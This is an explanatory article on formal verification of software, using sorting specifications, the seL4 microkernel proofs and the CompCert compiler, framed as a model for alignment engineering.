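# Formally verified software as a model for alignment engineering

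## What does it mean to prove that software is correct?

Formal verification means proving, with a machine checking the proof, that a program meets a precise mathematical description of what it must do. It matters to AI alignment because an alignment technique (a method meant to make an AI model pursue what its developers intend) can be right on paper and still fail if the code that implements it is wrong. A few software projects have proved their code correct in this sense, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, the CompCert C compiler and the HACL* cryptographic library, but they are exceptions. Kleppmann (2025) noted in *Prediction* that most formal verification happens in research projects and that industrial engineers seldom attempt it, even for medical devices and aircraft.

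Bugs are especially hard to notice in machine learning. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) gives the example of a bug that corrupts the gradients, the numbers a training program uses to adjust a network. Learning may stall, but noisy data, a poor choice of model or numerical instability can also stall it. Because developers are used to these problems, they tend to blame them first, and the bug can remain indefinitely.

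### A specification, one condition at a time

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do, and the implementation is the code that does it. Even a function as familiar as sorting a list of whole numbers takes some care to specify. Gernot Heiser, one of the researchers behind seL4, builds up the specification step by step in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog microkerneldude. The table follows his order and gives, for each new condition, a wrong program that meets every condition so far.

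| Condition added | A wrong program that passes | Its answer to [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| The output is as long as the input | Return the input untouched | [3, 1, 3] |
| No number is smaller than the one before it | Count up from 0 to the right length | [0, 1, 2] |
| Every number in the output occurs in the input | Repeat the smallest number | [1, 1, 1] |
| Every number occurs equally often in both | None | Only [1, 3, 3] passes |

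The counting program is Heiser's own example. For the third row he has a subtler one, a function that turns [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. The first three conditions are not enough even when the numbers in the input are all different, though Heiser says they would be. For the input [1, 2, 3], the output [1, 1, 1] has the right length, is in order, and contains only numbers from the input. Slips like this are easy to make, and Heiser declined to write out the last condition even semi-formally because he was sure he would "stuff it up".

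It is short once one has the right notion. Write count(x, L) for the number of times x occurs in the list L. Then for every list A and every whole number x,

count(x, sort(A)) = count(x, A).

This condition implies the ones about length and where the numbers come from, so two requirements remain. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses the same two to define a correct sorting function. For every input, the output must be in order and be a permutation (a rearrangement) of the input.

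A program is functionally correct if it does what its specification says and nothing else. A function that sorts the list but also overwrites neighbouring memory is not functionally correct. The words "proved correct" mean little to someone who hasn't read the specification, since the program that counts up from 0 is provably correct against the first two rows of the table. The two requirements also don't cover speed, so a sorting function that takes a century can still meet them.

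The specification itself can be proved right only in part. An earlier version of the textbook chapter, Princeton's *Insertion Sort*, defines "in order" twice, once by comparing neighbours and once by comparing every pair of positions, and has the student prove that the definitions agree. That raises confidence, but both definitions might still miss what the author wanted. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that "the right system" is an idea in people's minds, and a formal proof can only start from something formal.

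### From the algorithm to the hardware

A sorting function exists at several levels: the abstract algorithm, the source code that a programmer writes, the machine code that a compiler makes from it, and the hardware that runs the machine code. A proof about one level carries over to the next only if something links the two.

A single line of source code can make a program differ from the algorithm it implements. Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the number, and repeating. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in a well-known programming book. Two decades later, *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported that Bentley's program had a bug, and that Bloch's own version in the Java standard library had contained the same bug for about nine years. Both programs compute the middle position as (low + high) / 2. This is correct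 for mathematical integers, but an ordinary Java integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. A larger sum wraps round to a negative number, so the program looks for a list entry that does not exist. The failure requires a list of about a billion entries, which nobody had in the 1980s. Mergesort, a standard sorting method that also works by halving, has the same bug when programmers compute the middle this way.

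A proof about source code does not rule out errors introduced by the compiler. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes such an error from August 2025, when a bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips affected a step that picks out the most likely next words for Claude models. The step sometimes returned completely wrong results, although the same code gave correct ones on ordinary processors. Ruling out such errors requires either a further proof that the machine code behaves as the source code does or a compiler that somebody has proved correct.

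Machine code runs on physical hardware, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that a proof's predictions no longer apply if a chip is faulty or a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

Refinement is the usual way to connect the levels that mathematics can reach. It is a proof that a more abstract description of a system allows every behaviour of a detailed one. The abstract description may leave choices open. For example, if a specification asks for a list of people in order of age, two people aged 40 may come in either order. A program that always leaves them in their original order refines this specification, because the specification permits everything the program does, but a program that loses one of them does not. Refinements can be chained, so if the machine code refines the source code and the source code refines the specification, the machine code refines the specification.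 Klein and colleagues explain that, for a large class of properties, a proof about the abstract description also holds for the detailed one.

The trusted base is everything that is not itself proved but must be right for the proof to hold of the running system. It always includes the specification and the program that checks the proof. For seL4 it also includes some hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the processor. The trusted base can be surprisingly large. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) traces what a verified program depends on, then what those tools depend on in turn. For Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one machine, it finds no complete proof for the compiler, the Windows system or the run-time libraries that the verification relies on. Unproved parts like these can contain serious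 bugs. According to kirancodes' *who watches the watchers*, an AI system ran many test inputs through a compression library proved in the Lean language, and the most serious bug it found was in Lean's own unproved run-time code.

### Proof by hand and proof by solver

In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, a person or an AI system writes the proof and a small core program checks it. Insertion sort is a good first exercise. Like many people arranging a hand of cards, it sets the first number aside, sorts the others, then inserts the first where it belongs. The textbook proof requires showing that inserting a number into an ordered list gives an ordered list, and that the result is a rearrangement of the old list plus the new number.

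The rest of the proof is by induction on the length of the list. An empty list is already in order. Now suppose the method correctly sorts every list of n numbers. Given n + 1 numbers, it sets one aside and sorts the remaining n, which works by assumption. The two facts then guarantee that putting back the number it set aside yields an ordered rearrangement of the whole list. So the method works for one number, hence for two, and so on for every length.

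A person enters the proof as a series of commands, and after each one the proof assistant displays what is still left to prove. If the program is wrong, what is left is false. Selsam and colleagues give the example of a function that should compute the derivative of log(1 + eˣ), which a programmer has mistakenly written as 1/(1 + eˣ). After a few commands, the remaining goal is 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is false for every x except 0. In this case, the right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have used. Once a proof is complete, people can rely on it without understanding it, because the small core has checked every step.

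The other approach leaves most of the reasoning to an SMT solver, a program such as Z3 that automatically decides many of the small logical claims that make up a proof. The programmer annotates the code with a precondition (what must be true of the input), a postcondition (what will be true of the output) and, for each loop, an invariant (a statement that stays true on every pass). A tool turns the annotated program into a list of logical claims. The solver searches for a counterexample to each claim, and if it establishes that none exists, the claim is proved.

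SBV, a Haskell library that passes such questions to a solver, includes Bloch's faulty line as a worked example. The solver finds that the sum can overflow when low and high both equal 2,147,483,647, which gives a middle position of −1. For the repaired computation, it proves that no overflow can occur and that the result is right. Neither check requires building a list with a billion entries. Bloch concluded that programs must be tested as well as proved correct. That is sound advice, but Bentley's proof failed specifically because it treated the computer's integers as mathematical integers. Trying to prove the source code correct with 32-bit arithmetic included exposes the bug immediately.

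Even "automatic" verification takes some human work. Filliâtre, in *Insertion sort (arrays)*, verifies the card-player's method in this style with a tool called Why3. The postcondition takes two short lines, one for order and one for permutation, but the invariants took more thought. To make room for a number, the program shifts larger ones a place to the right, so halfway through, one number may appear in the array twice while the number to be inserted is missing. The array is then not a permutation of the input, so the invariant has to state that it would be one again if the program put the missing number back into the gap. Filliâtre also gives a version that swaps neighbours, which runs more slowly but is easier to prove correct.

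A solver may also return no answer. Huang and colleagues stress that a failed proof attempt does not show that the program is wrong. No tool can settle the correctness of every program, so the engineer adjusts the code, the specification or the annotations and tries again. With a proof assistant, people can tackle any property for which they can find an argument, but this takes more labour. A solver is also a large program that belongs to the trusted base unless something else checks its results, and seL4's developers rate the assurance from the solver Z3 below that from the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They still use both kinds of tool, with the proof assistant handling the long argument about the C code and solvers helping to extend it to the machine code.

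### What a proof adds to testing

A test runs the program on one input. There are 2³²⁰ possible lists of ten 32-bit integers, a number with 97 digits, so even at this length a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them. A proof covers all of them, along with lists of every other length the specification allows.

TimSort shows the difference in practice. Tim Peters developed this sorting method for Python in 2002, and it later became the default in Java and Android, on billions of devices. In 2013 a group including de Gouw and de Boer tried to prove it correct and failed. TimSort divides a list into stretches that are already in order and stores their lengths in a small array. The array is big enough only if each length is greater than the sum of the next two. The program checked this only for the three most recent stretches, on the assumption that it would then hold for all of them. The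 attempted proof showed that this assumption was wrong, and the group then constructed an input that crashed the program. *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) presents a repaired version with a machine-checked proof that this bug is gone. *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, a later paper by Beckert, Sanders and colleagues, reports a complete verification of a Java version of one of the fastest general-purpose sorting algorithms, so the method can work beyond textbook programs.

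Engineers still test software after proving it correct. The seL4 project runs hundreds of tests on every change to the code, partly to cover code that the proofs leave out and partly to check whether the specification describes what the developers meant. Testing before a proof also saves effort, because mistakes are easier to find that way. Diminished Capacity's *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* recommends first running a sorting function on huge numbers of random lists and checking each output against the specification. A mismatch may expose a mistake in the code or in the specification.

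### The trained network

In every example so far, a person decided what the program should do and then wrote it. AI developers write a training pipeline (the code, data and settings that turn a network with random weights into a finished model), and its code passes from algorithm to hardware like any other. Selsam and colleagues proved that their small training system computes gradients that are correct on average, but their theorem does not cover the behaviour of the trained network, which comes from numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand. Even a proof about the weights can fail to apply to the deployed system. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers may prove a property of an exported copy of a network while the deployed system runs something slightly different. Which links of the chain still exist for a trained network, given that it has no source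 code that sets out what it should do?

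## How was the seL4 kernel proved down to its machine code?

The seL4 kernel has a proof for every link from its specification to its machine code, at least on some processors. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware, so a single bug in it can damage anything else on the machine. A conventional kernel such as Linux includes device drivers, file systems and network code, and has millions of lines of code. A microkernel such as seL4 includes only what has to run in privileged mode and leaves everything else to ordinary programs.

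seL4 provides threads, separate memory spaces, messages between programs and a way to control which program may use what. It has no file system or network code, and its only device driver is for a timer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, described a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, with the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. The small size made this feasible. Heiser, in an article also titled *seL4* (2026), estimates that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the specification's size, so a system ten times as large would need about a hundred times the work. Even so, a microkernel is hard to verify for its size, because its functions depend heavily on one another and offer little scope for proving them piece by piece.

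### One system call at four levels

The proofs connect four descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification, a more detailed executable specification, the C code and the machine code. A system call, which is a program's request to the kernel, shows how these descriptions differ. seL4 had six system calls when Klein and colleagues described it in 2014. Five require a capability, an unforgeable token that gives its holder certain rights over one object. The sixth, yield, lets a thread give up the processor so that another can run.

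The 2009 abstract specification describes how the kernel chooses the next thread in only a few lines. The kernel collects all runnable threads and switches to any one of them, or to the idle thread, which does no useful work. Other parts of the specification are more exact. It fixes the format of every argument and error report, and it mostly uses 32-bit machine words, whereas Bentley's proof of binary search used unlimited integers.

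The executable specification adds the method for choosing the next thread. Threads wait in queues, one for each priority. The kernel searches the queues from the highest priority to the lowest, drops any thread that is not runnable, and switches to the first one that is. The team wrote this level in Haskell, a programming language that suited both the operating-system developers and the proof specialists, and a tool translated it into Isabelle/HOL. The developers could also run the Haskell version on simulated hardware and try real programs on it. A mistake in the translation could not undermine the theorem, because the proofs concern the translated version and the C code, not the Haskell prototype.

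The team then wrote the C code by hand, because running the Haskell would have required automatic memory clean-up, which is unsuitable for real-time use, and supporting code much larger than the kernel. In the C code, a queue is a doubly linked list, in which each thread's record stores the memory addresses (pointers) of the records before and after it. The model of C used to translate the code into Isabelle/HOL had to be accurate, because otherwise the theorem would be about a different program. The team modelled memory as bytes at numbered addresses and had to prove that every pointer was safe to follow. To keep the model manageable, the programmers avoided some features of C, such as goto statements and calls through function pointers.

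Finally, a compiler turns the C code into the machine code that runs.

### Matching every step

Klein and colleagues treated each level as a machine that moves from state to state. To show that a concrete machine refines an abstract one, they defined a relation R between their states. R(s, σ) means that the concrete state s and the abstract state σ describe the same situation, for instance that a linked list in s holds the same threads, in the same order, as a simple list in σ. They then proved the following for every kind of step:

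if R(s, σ) holds and the concrete machine can go from s to s′, then the abstract machine can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

Computer scientists call this forward simulation. If the two machines start in matching states, they still match after one step, hence after two, and so on. Every run of the concrete machine therefore matches a run that the abstract machine allows, as refinement requires.

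Suppose threads A and B have priority 5, C has priority 3, and D cannot run because it is waiting for a message. When A yields, the executable specification switches to B. The abstract specification allows a switch to A, B, C or the idle thread, so it has a matching step. If the executable specification could switch to D, the proof would fail because no abstract step would match. But if it searched the queues in the wrong order and switched to C, the proof would still succeed. In 2009, then, refinement of the abstract specification guaranteed nothing about priorities. The proof that the C code follows the executable specification did cover them, but people had to read that specification to judge whether its order was the intended one.

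The model places almost no limits on the programs that run on the kernel. Between system calls, they may change any memory they can access in any way, so the theorem holds for malicious programs as well as buggy ones. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Together, these proofs show that the C code refines the abstract specification. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team finished on July 29, 2009, when they removed the last "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof in Isabelle.

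### Why invariants took so much of the work

Knowing that two states match is rarely enough to prove the next step. For example, to take a thread off a queue, the C code follows the links to the neighbouring records and overwrites parts of them. If a link pointed to the wrong place, the kernel would corrupt unrelated data, so this step can be proved only if every link in the queue is already known to point to the right record. This is an invariant, a fact that must hold before and after every kernel operation. About 80% of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved were about preserving invariants.

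Invariants take a lot of work to prove because every part of the kernel has to preserve them. Code that deletes a page table (a record of which memory a program can use) is unrelated to scheduling, but it writes to memory, so someone has to prove that it leaves the queues intact. Making the kernel faster often adds invariants. For example, the priority queues repeat information from the threads' own records, and the team had to prove that the two always agree. Some operations also break an invariant temporarily, as Filliâtre's insertion sort does when one number is missing from the array. Adding a record to a linked list takes several writes, and the list is not well formed until the last of them.

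The team designed the kernel to reduce this work. After start-up, a program that needs a new kernel object has to supply the memory itself, using a capability for that memory, so seL4 does not choose it. The proof then has to show that the new object lies wholly inside free memory and overlaps nothing else, but not that the policy for allocating memory is sensible. No old references to memory may remain when the kernel reuses it. The kernel finds them using a tree that records which capabilities were derived from which.

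Interrupts, such as signals from a network card, were another concern. If one could arrive between any two steps of an operation, each step would have to leave the kernel in a state that every interrupt handler could work with. seL4 avoids this by running with interrupts mostly off and checking for them at a few chosen points. When it finds one, it abandons the current operation, returns to the boundary between kernel and program, handles the interrupt there, and restarts the operation. Almost all operations are short enough to need no such check. Deleting an object can take much longer, so the kernel stores its progress in the last remaining capability for that object, which the team calls a zombie, and resumes from there.

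Klein and colleagues reported that, despite these restrictions, seL4 performed comparably to other fast kernels in its family. They also found that designing for proof often led to a cleaner design.

### Is the specification secure?

A functionally correct kernel can still be insecure. If the specification let any program read all memory, a kernel that allowed this would meet the specification. Later proofs therefore established security properties of the abstract specification. According to seL4's page on its proofs, integrity means that a program cannot modify data without authorisation, availability means that it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn information from other programs without authorisation.

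Confidentiality is harder to carry down to the code than the other properties because it compares two runs of the system. If the runs differ only in a secret, a program with no right to the secret must observe the same thing in both. Refinement alone does not preserve confidentiality. The abstract specification of 2009 allowed a switch to any runnable thread, so a kernel that chose the thread according to a secret bit would still have refined it. Other programs could then have worked out the bit from the order in which threads ran. The confidentiality theorem applies only between domains, which are groups of threads that take turns on a schedule set in advance.

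The theorems also hold only if the system is set up correctly. Integrity cannot protect one component from another that holds a capability to write to its memory. For some configurations, the developer can use a language called capDL to specify which capabilities each component should hold. A proved program then sets up the system to match that description at startup.

Moving the security proofs to a new processor can require new proof techniques. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, gives an example in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). The 64-bit Arm version supports virtual processors and floating-point arithmetic, whose data may stay in physical registers after the kernel has switched to another thread. Barry's team needed new techniques to handle this leftover data.

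The seL4 manual describes in English what programmers can expect each system call to do for the program that makes it. Nobody has proved that the abstract specification implies those descriptions, as Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*. Calls that wait for another program are especially difficult. A program that calls seL4_Recv may sleep until a different program sends a signal, and any number of unrelated events may occur in the meantime. The existing proofs treat each entry into the kernel separately, so a theorem about the whole call has to join results about separate entries. Sison found no earlier kernel verification that had done this for calls that wait. His group had almost finished the proofs for a few cases by mid-2026.

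### From C to the binary

The 2009 proof covered the kernel only down to its C code and assumed that GCC, a compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, would compile it correctly. But compilers contain bugs, and they may also interpret an ambiguous part of the C language differently from the model in Isabelle. For example, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists a fix for a case where GCC 14.2 miscompiled seL4_Yield, the function a program uses to make the yield call, on RISC-V processors.

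The seL4 team checks the machine code that GCC produces for the kernel instead of proving GCC itself correct, a method known as translation validation. The check relies on a formal model of the processor's instructions in HOL4, another proof assistant. An automatic tool combines this model with the Isabelle model of the C code and uses the SMT solvers Z3 and SONOLAR to help prove that the machine code refines the C code. If the check succeeds, the compiler and the linker, which joins compiled pieces into one program, no longer need to be trusted.

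With this link in place, any thread the machine code picks after a yield is one the abstract specification allows. Klein and colleagues note that the result is not strictly a single theorem in Isabelle/HOL, because part of the argument comes from the solvers, but the statements still fit together logically.

### What the proofs assume

seL4's current list of assumptions covers the following:

- About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, and a similar amount on other processors, are correct. They mainly handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware.
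- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel and put it into a correct initial state.
- The kernel correctly manages the caches and the TLB, a store of recent address translations inside the processor.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write to memory directly, as many network cards can, do not overwrite the kernel.
- Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel itself is running. The team has proved the conditions it believes are needed for this, but Isabelle does not check that the set of conditions is complete.
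- For confidentiality only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can pass. The project states openly that this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

Faults can remain where the proof relies on these assumptions. The July 2026 release fixed a crash in cache maintenance that affected even verified configurations. Some of the assumptions could themselves be proved. The team once proved the boot code of an earlier version correct down to an executable specification, and other groups have verified similar assembly code. Combining such results with the existing proofs in a single framework is still difficult.

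### Which versions have proofs

Each proof applies to a particular configuration, which is a type of processor with certain build settings. Turning on a feature that the proof doesn't cover can mean the proof no longer applies to the kernel. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and more recent news with *The seL4 verification project* by Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW Sydney research group that created seL4.

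| Configuration | C code meets the specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, supporting virtual machines | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, supporting virtual machines | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time scheduling | Yes, since 2026 | No | No |
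| Any processor, using several cores | No | No | No |

The 32-bit Arm version has the most complete set of proofs and is the only one for which the Foundation lists a proof of system initialisation. The Foundation's page does not list a machine-code proof for RISC-V, but Trustworthy Systems does, and Heiser announced it in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021) as the first for any 64-bit processor. Nick Spinale of Colias Group is now extending the tools for machine-code proofs with funding from the Foundation.

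The real-time version lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor and strictly limits how much time each may use. Its proof of functional correctness on RISC-V was complete by July 2026, and work on the 64-bit Arm version continues.

The lack of a multicore proof is a serious limitation, since most modern processors have several cores. On a single core with interrupts off, only one kernel operation runs at a time, but on several cores, two operations could try to change the same queue at once. A proof would then have to consider every way their steps might interleave. An unproved version of seL4 avoids this with a lock that lets only one core into the kernel at a time. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney found that this can add about 50% overhead to critical operations. The project is instead trying to prove a multikernel, which runs an independent kernel on each core and needs no such lock.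 The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that work to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

### Why timing leaks escape the theorem

A processor's instruction set defines what each instruction does to registers and memory, but not how long it takes. The seL4 proofs use models at this level, so two runs that differ only in speed look identical in the proofs, even though the difference in timing can reveal a secret on real hardware.

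*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) illustrates the problem with two programs, T and S, that have separate memory but share a cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. Suppose S loads some of its data into the cache. If T then uses memory that maps to the same part of the cache, T's data pushes out S's data, and S's next access to it is slow. Otherwise, the access is fast. S can therefore learn something about what T did by timing its own accesses, without reading T's memory. T may also deliberately use the cache this way to send S a secret.

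Time protection is a set of kernel mechanisms meant to close these channels. The kernel divides the large caches so that T and S each have their own part. It cannot divide the small caches and other stores inside a core, so it flushes them, or resets them to a fixed state, when it switches from T to S. Since the length of the switch could depend on what T did, the kernel also delays the start of S until a fixed moment, late enough to allow for the slowest possible switch.

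The kernel needs help from the hardware to do all this. Earlier work by Qian Ge and colleagues, which Sison summarises, found that the x86 and Arm processors they examined had no way to flush some of the state inside a core, which left some timing channels impossible to close. Trustworthy Systems now works with ETH Zürich on Cheshire, a RISC-V platform that has the missing features. One of its instructions flushes all the state inside a core and then waits until a set time. The kernel can also choose the size of each part of Cheshire's large cache and flush the parts individually.

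The proof that seL4 enforces time protection was still unfinished in September 2026. The 2024 plan was to have the abstract specification record every memory address the kernel touches, then prove that each address belongs to the domain running at the time. Changing the specification broke many existing proofs, and Sison counted more than 685 breakages even after the first repairs. The C code also touches addresses that don't appear in the abstract specification, which complicated the refinement.

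Sison's group has since replaced the running record with an invariant that references to kernel objects never point outside a fixed set of addresses. In June 2026 the proof of this invariant for the abstract specification was in progress, and refinement down to the C code was the next step. In September, Sison reported in *Where are we with time protection* (2026) that the new approach had removed the main cause of the broken proofs.

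Communication between domains can also leak information. Suppose S may send data to T through shared memory but must learn nothing from T. Even if T only reads the data, it can change what is in the cache, and S can detect this by timing its next access. The group has implemented one-way communication on Cheshire that is meant to prevent such leaks, but has not yet proved that it does.

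## How was the CompCert compiler proved correct?

CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a proof that covers every program it compiles, whereas the seL4 team has to repeat its machine-code check for every new version of the kernel. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, the French computer science institute, began work on the compiler around 2005 and released it in 2008. They wrote most of it in the proof assistant Rocq.

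A compiler bug can make correct source code give wrong results, as one did for Claude models in August 2025. Leroy noted in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that such bugs matter less for ordinary software, because testers run the compiled program and can catch the compiler's errors along with the programmer's. They matter most where proofs are meant to replace tests. Some makers of critical software turned off the compiler's optimisations and reviewed the assembly code by hand, which took time and left the programs slow.

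Researchers published a correctness proof for a compiler of arithmetic expressions in 1967 and had a machine check such a proof in 1972, long before CompCert. Blazy (2023) notes in *Verified compilation*, her lectures on CompCert, that a similar proof is now a textbook exercise. Leroy wanted to prove the correctness of a compiler that industry could use.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem is about observable behaviour. A behaviour records whether a program finishes or runs forever, and lists its inputs and outputs in order, including system calls and accesses to hardware devices. Write S ⇓ B if program S can have behaviour B. Then for every source program S and compiled program C,

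if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S is safe, then C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B for every behaviour B.

Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler accepted S and produced C. S is safe if none of its possible runs has undefined behaviour, meaning an action whose result the C standard does not define. In words, the compiled program does only what the source program allows. This is refinement again, with the source program as the specification.

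The source and compiled programs need not have exactly the same behaviours, because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as whether to run f or g first in f() + g(). In Blazy's example, f adds 1 to a shared variable and returns the result, and g subtracts 1 and returns the result. If the variable starts at 0, the sum is 1 when f runs first and −1 when g does.

If every behaviour of the source program meets a specification, the theorem implies that every behaviour of the compiled program does too. In *A formally verified compiler back-end*, Leroy (2009) considered proving only this weaker property. It would allow a compiled program to print 11 when the source program prints 7, if the specification requires only a prime number. But the compiler's proof would then depend on each application's specification, which the stronger theorem avoids.

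The theorem's first condition is that compilation succeeds. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so only testing can show whether CompCert accepts the programs people need. The proof rules out the compiler producing wrong code without reporting an error.

The second condition is that the source program has no undefined behaviour. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert*, a guide from the company that sells the compiler, gives the example of a program that creates a two-element array and then writes to a third element. The write may land in unused memory, in which case the program ends normally. It may overwrite the function's return address, with unpredictable effects. Or the optimiser may remove the write because nothing uses the value. The theorem permits all of these outcomes, so the user has to show separately that the source program is safe.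 AbsInt sells a tool for this, Astrée, which reports every possible run-time error but also raises some false alarms.

A safe program can still contain bugs, and CompCert preserves them in the compiled code. CompCert defines the result of integer overflow, which the C standard leaves undefined, so a C version of Bentley's binary search would still compute a negative middle position when the addition overflows.

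Like the specification of sorting, the theorem leaves out running time. In Leroy's early tests, the code CompCert produced was on average 12% slower than code from GCC at its second optimisation level. As with seL4, the omission also matters for keeping secrets. Cryptographers avoid branching on a secret bit, because the choice can show up in the timing, and instead use arithmetic that gives the same result. A compiler could turn the arithmetic back into a branch without violating the theorem. Blazy and colleagues modified CompCert to make CT-CompCert, and proved that it preserves this protection.

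### A chain of small translations

CompCert reaches assembly code through a series of intermediate languages. The table lists the main ones.

| Language | Form of the program at this point |
|---|---|
| CompCert C | The source program after parsing |
| Clight | Expressions have no side effects and one order of evaluation |
| C#minor | Type conversions and memory accesses are explicit |
| Cminor | Variables whose address the program uses are on the stack |
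| CminorSel | Operations suit the target processor |
| RTL | A graph of simple instructions, with unlimited temporary variables |
| LTL | Registers and stack slots replace the temporary variables |
| Linear | A list of instructions with labels and jumps |
| Mach | Each stack slot has a definite position in memory |
| Asm | Assembly instructions for the target processor |

AbsInt counts 20 passes, including optimisations that stay within one language. Leroy called the technology unremarkable, since most of it was in textbooks by the early 1990s. Unusually, though, every language has a mathematical definition of what its programs do. Many of the languages differ only slightly from their neighbours, which made the proofs easier to organise. Refinements can be chained, so once each pass has a proof, the whole series has one. But Leroy found that translations compiler textbooks treat as obvious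 were surprisingly hard to prove correct.

### Matching the steps

For each pass, the developers define a relation ≈ between states of the program before and after the translation. They then prove a simulation, which in its common form is as follows:

if S₁ ≈ C₁ and the original program can go from S₁ to S₂, then the translated program can go from C₁, in one or more steps, to some C₂ with S₂ ≈ C₂ and the same inputs and outputs along the way.

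Blazy introduces the method with a toy compiler for a machine that does arithmetic on a stack of numbers. "Load x" puts the value of x on the stack, "push 1" puts 1 there, "add" replaces the top two numbers with their sum, and "store a" moves the top number into the variable a. Here is how such a compiler translates a three-line program.

| Source line | Machine instructions | Variables afterwards, if x starts at 4 |
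|---|---|---|
| a := x + 1 | load x, push 1, add, store a | x = 4, a = 5 |
| b := a + x | load a, load x, add, store b | x = 4, a = 5, b = 9 |
| x := b | load b, store x | x = 9, a = 5, b = 9 |

A source state and a machine state match if the variables have the same values in both, the stack is empty, and the machine is about to run the first instruction for the next source line. The starting states match. The source program then executes its first line in one step, which sets a to 5. The machine takes four steps to do the same. Its stack holds 4 after the first step, 4 and 1 after the second, and 5 after the third. The fourth step empties the stack and sets a to 5, so the states match again. The three machine states in between match no source state, which the simulation allows.

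The real proof does this for every kind of statement and for all values at once. If the compiler omitted "store a", the machine would reach the second line with a number left on the stack and the wrong value in a, and the proof would fail.

Some source steps need no machine instructions. If the simulation allowed unlimited steps of this kind in a row, a compiler could turn an endless empty loop into a program that stops immediately, because every step of the loop would match the same machine state. The developers therefore assign a whole number to each source state and prove that every step without a machine instruction reduces this number. Since the number cannot go below zero, only finitely many such steps can occur in a row, so a source program that runs forever compiles to a program that also runs forever.

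This simulation runs in the opposite direction to seL4's. The seL4 team showed that the abstract machine can match every step of the detailed one, whereas here the compiled program matches every step of the source. (Researchers in each field call their own version "forward simulation".) The CompCert theorem needs the seL4 direction, but Leroy found the opposite direction much easier to prove, because the proof can follow the source program's execution. The easier proof is enough when the compiled program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same behaviour. If such a program can behave as the source does, it always will. This argument fails when the source has several possible behaviours, as f() + g() does, so the step that fixes the order of evaluation needs a proof in the seL4 direction.

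### Checking an answer instead of proving the program that finds it

RTL programs can use any number of temporary variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the fast storage it uses for arithmetic. Register allocation assigns each variable a location. Two variables can share a register unless the program still needs both values at the same time.

Take the same three lines, and suppose that only x is needed at the end. After the first line the program still needs x and a, so they must have different registers. After the second it needs only b, since the third line gives x a new value. Two registers are therefore enough, with x and b in R1 and a in R2. The code becomes

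R2 := R1 + 1
R1 := R2 + R1
R1 := R1

and the compiler can drop the last line.

Leroy's relation ≈ allows for this sharing by requiring a variable to equal its register only if the program may still use the variable's current value. After the second line, x is still 4 in the source program while R1 holds 9, so requiring every variable to equal its register would be too strict.

Compilers usually treat register allocation as colouring a graph. Each variable is a point, lines join variables that conflict, and the colours are registers. No known method quickly finds the best colouring in every case, so compilers use elaborate rules of thumb. CompCert's developers wrote their colouring code in OCaml, a general-purpose programming language, and did not prove it correct. For the 2009 version, they wrote a small checker in Rocq and proved it correct. It confirmed that conflicting variables had different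 registers and that each value was in the right kind of register. If the checker rejects an allocation, compilation stops.

This is translation validation with a proved checker. Let Validate(S, C) be a program that returns true only if C preserves the behaviour of S, and suppose someone has proved that it does so. Define a new compiler:

Comp′(S) = OK(C) if Comp(S) = OK(C) and Validate(S, C) = true; otherwise Comp′(S) = Error.

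Comp′ produces code only when the checker has accepted it, so the code is correct. This argument doesn't depend on how Comp works, so even a careless programmer or an AI system could have written Comp.

The approach saves work because a colouring is hard to find but easy to check. According to a post on the blog of Gallium, an Inria research group, Blazy and two colleagues proved a colouring program correct directly, in a proof of 4,800 lines. A checker is much simpler to prove correct, and developers can change the colouring method without redoing the proof.

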